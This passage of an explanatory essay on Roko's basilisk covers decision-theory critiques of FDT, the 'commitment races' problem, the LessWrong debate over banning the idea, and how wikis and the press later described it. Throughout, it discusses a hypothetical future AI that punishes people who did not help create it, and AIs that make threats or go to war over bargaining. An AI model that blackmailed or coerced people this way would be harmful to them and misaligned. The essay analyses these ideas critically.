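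However, FDT sometimes recommends paying. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 payment, so an FDT agent refuses. If her error rate is above 0.1%, paying is cheaper and the agent pays. It would also pay a blackmailer who carried out her threats regardless of how her victims would respond. The wiki page's advice never to give in is therefore stricter than FDT.

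The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains why he found the theory unconvincing. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never face a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

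Schwarz also describes a person who knows that having children would make them miserable, but who believes their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, this person would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Roko's AI is in a similar position. It would punish people at a loss to itself after it already existed, because otherwise it might have existed later or not at all. If Schwarz is right about FDT, an AI that followed it could have the kind of motive Roko described, at least when the people it threatened could predict it accurately.

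William MacAskill, another philosopher, makes a similar complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to choose the right box. FDT recommends the left box, because someone who would take it almost never finds a bomb there. MacAskill thinks people who know exactly what each option will bring should take the better one. The same principle counts against Alice's policy of refusal once she faces a Bob who will certainly punish her.

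These objections don't save Roko's argument, because an AI that follows CDT would have no reason to punish anyone. MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It might be computing different answers or giving the same answers in a different notation. Roko's argument requires a donor's thoughts about an AI to contain a copy of its reasoning, and if MacAskill is right, there may also be no fact about whether they do.

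Schwarz suggests a simpler way to resist blackmail, which is to be a CDT agent vengeful enough to refuse to pay in order to see the blackmailer suffer. People can therefore refuse to pay without accepting FDT. Academic interest in FDT also continued after the rejection. Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

### Commitment races

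V_V's point about committing first became a research problem. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents who care only about future consequences will give in to credible threats, and will make threats whenever they expect them to work. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the first to throw out their steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do it at once.

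"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. An AI in the distant future could therefore commit "first" if Alice worked out its commitment before making her own. This helps explain Yudkowsky's 2010 warning against thinking about blackmailers in detail.

Committing early also has risks. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that, before they meet, each resolve to punish bullies. They use different formulas for a fair bargain, so each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they end up at war.

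Yudkowsky's answer appears in a passage that editors must have added to the wiki page some years after 2015, since it responds to the debate about commitment races. Two players have $10 to divide and get nothing if they cannot agree. One demands $6 and won't accept less. Yudkowsky, as the other player, considers $5 fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The player demanding $6 then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and gains nothing by demanding more or committing earlier. Yudkowsky averages about $3.33 this way, less than the $4 he would get by always agreeing. The policy also depends on an idea of what is fair, and Kokotajlo's two AIs disagree about that.

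An April 2025 LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, is more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that an agent which stubbornly demands everything has no bargaining power in acausal trade, because the agent is either stupid or was created by a more intelligent being, in which case others will bargain with its creator. Researchers are still interested in the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, linked to Kokotajlo's post in a research agenda published in April 2026.

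In 2010, Yudkowsky wanted a formal proof that ignoring blackmail works, and the wiki page says that nobody has formally defined a "blackmail-free equilibrium", a stable situation in which blackmail doesn't benefit the blackmailer. Nobody has proved that TDT or UDT agents would give in to blackmail, either. The wiki page suggests that if they would, this would be a reason to look for a better decision theory.

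More recently, a LessWrong user argued that a version of the basilisk might work on humans. In this version, the AI can have almost any goal that its existence would serve. The user disputed Yudkowsky's claim about human ignorance, saying that a person only has to understand the short piece of reasoning that leads the AI to punish people, not its whole mind. But that reasoning has to include the AI's choice between punishing and bluffing, which a human cannot check. One reply suggested writing the argument as a computer program to see whether a rational agent could reason itself into being blackmailed. Another said that people decide, rather than discover, whether such extortion works on them, because the AI has an incentive to extort people only if they act on the threat.

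## How did readers and later accounts respond to the post?

Nobody in the 136 comments under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* defended the popular story that Roko had wanted donations. Readers argued mostly about what Yudkowsky's ban revealed about his beliefs and whether it was a sensible way to treat an idea that might be dangerous. One reader praised the new wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, as "thorough and even-handed". The page is thorough, but it is LessWrong's own account. It attributes the ban to "a general site policy against spreading potential information hazards", which makes an angry decision sound routine.

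### How plausible did Yudkowsky find it?

V_V, the user who also disputed Bensinger's decision theory, collected the most alarming lines from Yudkowsky's 2010 reply. V_V concluded that Yudkowsky had thought somebody could develop Roko's argument into a correct one, and that "he was genuinely scared by it". Bensinger pointed out that in one of those lines, about a person at SIAI having nightmares, Yudkowsky was quoting Roko. The other lines were Yudkowsky's own, and Bensinger agreed that fear of some unknown variant had been one of Yudkowsky's motives.

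The commenter anon85, who had argued that many users found something like the basilisk plausible, argued that Yudkowsky did too. Bensinger thought "a serious risk" was too vague to argue about, so he said instead that he would be greatly surprised if Yudkowsky gave even a 5% probability to "a realistic quick fix" that made Roko's argument work on humans. anon85 agreed that a quick fix was unlikely, but guessed that Yudkowsky gave about a 10% probability to "some viable version" existing.

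The two numbers are compatible. A quick fix that works on humans is only one way a viable version might exist, so Yudkowsky could have put 3% on the quick fix and 10% on there being any viable version. But neither number came from him. The closest thing to his own estimate is a remark that RationalWiki quotes in *Roko's basilisk*, where he gives "probability ~0" to a Friendly AI torturing people who didn't help it exist, and adds that he never said otherwise. The remark doesn't cover AIs that are not friendly.

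anon85's better argument was about time. If Yudkowsky had only been angry, he would have shouted at Roko or banned him. Instead he banned a subject, and kept it banned for years. Bensinger answered that angry people don't aim carefully, and that the fear of variants had probably counted for less than the outrage, as a "small probability of large costs". Anger may explain the day of the deletion, but it doesn't explain five years. Still, the length of the ban says little about the probability Yudkowsky had in mind, since he thought even a very improbable harm was reason enough to keep such ideas off a website.

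Another user thought Yudkowsky expected "sufficiently clever idiots competing to shoot off their own feet" to eventually find a way to get themselves blackmailed. Someone else defended the ban on similar grounds, arguing that even if Roko's method doesn't work, a public thread encourages people who love decision theory and can't resist a puzzle to look for one that does. In reply, one user said there was nothing to find, because humans know too little about future AIs.

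One newcomer suspected that the affair was a publicity stunt because it had brought LessWrong so much attention. Bensinger replied that complicated secret plots are rare outside fiction and successful ones are rarer. Another user pointed out that the site had no advertising and that the publicity had been bad.

### Should people debate dangerous ideas in public?

V_V also objected to the secrecy. In 2010 LessWrong was the main forum for discussing AI safety, and its users were unusually interested in decision theory, so V_V could think of no better place to examine a possible flaw in an AI design. V_V expected somebody to refute the argument if it was wrong, and thought everyone who might build such an AI needed to know about it if it was right.

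Bensinger replied that if the basilisk was a real danger, discussing it put people at risk of torture, and people should raise such ideas in private first. If it wasn't dangerous, he said, the argument was transparently bad and there was no important reason to discuss it. He was not defending the ban, and wrote that publishing every risky idea and banning everyone who publishes one "aren't the only two options".

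V_V asked which private channels he meant, arguing that no mailing list reaches every future designer of a powerful AI. Roko had no particular reason to trust SIAI with the problem, V_V said, and SIAI had no power over other people's projects. V_V added that someone else might have published the argument later, leaving less time to deal with it.

V_V is right about ordinary design flaws, which are usually easier to fix when more people know about them. The basilisk is different because, by its own logic, learning about it exposes a person to the threat. But Bensinger's reply doesn't address Yudkowsky's stated uncertainty about whether somebody could repair the argument. A few competent people could have looked into that privately and then published their reasons for thinking readers were safe.

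Other users compared the ban to safety engineering. One defender of Yudkowsky said that German nuclear power stations train office staff to avoid paper cuts, which sounds absurd to outsiders but keeps everyone in the habit of caution. An opponent of the ban replied that a programmer worried about a security hole should ask many experts to test the code, and that keeping the code secret makes it less safe. The defender answered that a programmer can choose not to run doubtful code, and that discussing the idea in public is like running such code untested on a critical system.

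The most confident opponent of secrecy compared the basilisk to the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the concept of God alone. People can be sure such an argument is wrong before they find the mistake. The commenter also said a valid basilisk would only be a reason to change one's decision theory. Someone objected that this approach ignores the paradox instead of solving it. It also does little for readers who are frightened by the conclusion and can't easily dismiss it.

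The reader who had praised the wiki page thought censorship was likely to fail on the internet, because the author can post elsewhere and someone else may have the same idea. This reader thought it better to work out a defence. Houshalter, who had cited the removal of Reddit posts about Tesla as censorship that worked, added that moderators there can hide a user's comments from everyone except that user, and believed most people never notice. When a user called Lumifer doubted this, someone cited a Reddit user who had taken three years to find out. Lumifer replied that extreme cases are poor evidence about ordinary ones, since some women don't realise they are pregnant until they give birth.

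Nobody had more than anecdotal evidence, but Houshalter had already granted that people notice when a moderator removes a whole post that many have read, as happened with Roko's. By August 2015 the basilisk had its own forum on Reddit, and *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites a thread there about "slaying" it.

Bensinger thought Roko could have made his case without the blackmail, by arguing that utilitarians will commit atrocities for the greater good, that CEV is utilitarian, and that CEV is therefore immoral and dangerous. Houshalter objected that this version leaves out what makes the basilisk disturbing, that "you are the one who is going to be tortured". Another user answered that not wanting to be tortured is a reason to stop people from building the AI, but doesn't affect whether utilitarianism is true. Houshalter's point helps explain why the idea spread, since few people outside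 LessWrong would have repeated a plain objection to CEV.

Bensinger's comparison with string theory also drew an objection from a commenter, who said that LessWrong's founding essays treat philosophy and frequentism, one of the main schools of statistics, just as dismissively. Bensinger replied that he had objected only to misleading the public about academic opinion, and the commenter agreed.

Some people who found the thread were worried. One, who had just started reading about the basilisk, asked why an AI that already existed would need to torture anybody, and whether it was "already too late" to stop reading. Another asked, "So do I have to worry or not?", and somebody replied, "No".

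### RationalWiki's new introduction

By March 2021 RationalWiki's editors had dropped "an argument used", the phrase Bensinger had complained about. The introduction to *Roko's basilisk* now said the basilisk resembles Pascal's wager because it suggests that people should weigh punishment against reward and "accept particular singularitarian ideas or financially support their development". The new wording no longer implies that anyone used the argument to raise money, but it still presents donating as the conclusion, the reading Bensinger had rejected.

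The rest of the article is more accurate. It says part of Roko's motivation was to point out "a possible flaw in the CEV proposal", and it quotes his comment about replacing CEV. One of its footnotes corrects the main text's claim about SIAI donors and their partners, noting that the passage in Roko's earlier post "does not mention money".

There is no evidence that Bensinger's post led to any of these changes. The editors cite it only to show that the ban had ended. They also link to a copy of Roko's post and its comments, which they could have used to make the corrections.

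They kept their larger criticism, that LessWrong advocates almost all of the premises behind the basilisk. They also kept the religious comparison that Bensinger partly blamed for the confusion, advising readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". But their advice to frightened readers is kind and practical. They point out that nobody has to obey a decision theory, suggest spending time with people outside LessWrong or seeing a therapist, and repeat Yudkowsky's policy of ignoring acausal blackmail.

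### The "nervous breakdowns"

In October 2021 LessWrong users discussed a sentence in Wikipedia's article on their site, which claimed that Yudkowsky "had stated that it caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns". Bensinger, a former Wikipedia administrator, objected that none of the three sources cited for the claim supported it. He suspected that it came from a 2012 article in the *New York Observer*, which had reported a rumour about one reader, and that the rumour was a garbled version of Roko's remark about nightmares. The accounts differ as follows:

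| Account | Who suffered | What they suffered | Who is said to have reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's post, 2010 | One person at SIAI | "terrible nightmares" | Roko |
| Yudkowsky's deletion notice, 2010 | "at least some readers" | "actual psychological damage" | Yudkowsky |
| *New York Observer*, 2012 | One reader | A nervous breakdown | Nobody ("rumor has it") |
| *Slate*, 2014 | "several LessWrong users" | Nightmares, and "the point of breakdown" | Yudkowsky |
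| Wikipedia, 2021 | "some readers" | "nervous breakdowns" | Yudkowsky |

Bensinger was right that Wikipedia's wording had no good source, but his explanation leaves out two of these accounts. *Slate* is a likelier origin than the *Observer* because, like Wikipedia, it refers to several people and names Yudkowsky as the source. Yudkowsky had written that Roko's post caused "psychological damage" to more than one reader, although that could mean something much milder than a breakdown. *Slate* seems to have combined his notice with Roko's remark. It also presented Roko as the cause of the nightmares, but the person at SIAI was having them before he posted.

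A user arguing the other side said that nobody had found a specific denial from Yudkowsky that would meet Wikipedia's standards of evidence. Bensinger answered that an editor doesn't need strong evidence to remove a claim that never had good evidence.

Bensinger also objected to Wikipedia's statement that Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post because the idea was "a genuinely dangerous thought". Those words are from Yudkowsky's 2010 reply, where he said a person has to be really clever to come up with such a thought. Bensinger admitted that the reply was ambiguous, and he thought Wikipedia should quote it and report the competing readings, including Yudkowsky's own, without choosing between them.

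As of November 2026, Wikipedia's article on the basilisk itself is better on most of these points. It reports that one person had nightmares, mentions no breakdowns, describes Yudkowsky's worry about variants, and credits Bensinger with the view that Roko was arguing against building such an AI. But a later passage still describes the basilisk as a proposal that rational people should help to create the AI, and the article still says that Yudkowsky called it "a genuinely dangerous thought". Its introduction says that reports of panicked users were "later dismissed as exaggerations or inconsequential", which is too dismissive given Yudkowsky's notice and the distressed readers who wrote to RationalWiki.

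### David Gerard's part in both wikis

Bensinger suspected that RationalWiki's version had spread because other writers copied it. David Gerard, who has been a Wikipedia administrator since 2004 and also runs RationalWiki's servers, worked on the subject at both wikis. He is apparently not the Gerard who answered Roko in July 2010, since he began posting on LessWrong that October.

According to a long, hostile 2024 essay about Gerard, he started working on RationalWiki's basilisk article in early 2013 and returned to it hundreds of times. Two days after *Slate*'s article appeared, he began editing a passage about the basilisk that another administrator had added to Wikipedia's LessWrong article the day before. He later fought to keep a statement implying that the topic had been taboo for five years. His opponents said that people had been discussing it normally before the ban ended. Both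 sides were partly right, since the ban had weakened before it formally ended.

The essay also quotes Gerard telling other Wikipedia editors that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to give, kept rating "give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk" as an excellent use of charity. Bensinger had disputed an earlier form of this claim about money.

The essay's writer admits to not being neutral, and Gerard declined to comment for it. On Wikipedia he defended his edits by saying that articles should follow what reliable publications report, and *Slate* and the *Observer* had covered the basilisk. The essay doesn't connect him with the claim about breakdowns, but it does suggest that readers who checked RationalWiki against Wikipedia were not always comparing independent accounts. Gerard's history also complicates Bensinger's picture of outsiders working from rumours,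 because he posted more than 3,000 comments on LessWrong before he left in 2014.

### Later coverage

The version in which people must help the AI or suffer became more popular after Bensinger's post. In a 2018 episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer decides to work on an AI, reasoning that if the rise of AIs is inevitable, they will "punish those of us who did not help them get there". The same year, the singer Grimes and Elon Musk began dating after discovering that they had made the same pun on the basilisk's name. According to publicity for one of her songs, listening to it would make future AI overlords "less likely to delete your offspring". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* said that anyone exposed to the basilisk has to choose between helping to create it and risking the consequences.

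Bloggers have disagreed about whether LessWrong users believed in the basilisk. *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020) calls the idea "basically a meme used to mock LW" and says it is unclear how seriously anyone took it, although the 2016 survey had already partly answered that question. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* repeats *Slate*'s sentence about several users being on the point of breakdown. The same blog post acknowledges that some people who fear superintelligent AI reject every version of the basilisk, but still treats the story as a sign of how much power rationalists expect such an AI to have.

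The basilisk returned to the news in 2025 because of the Zizians, a small offshoot of the rationalist community that reporters have linked to a series of killings. In July the *New York Times* reported that the group's founder, Ziz LaSota, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted LaSota's blog, which described a fear of being tortured "by a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" for continuing to try to save the world. That fear is almost the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little. The blog is evidence that at least one former LessWrong reader took a related idea very seriously, but it is weak evidence about the site's other users.
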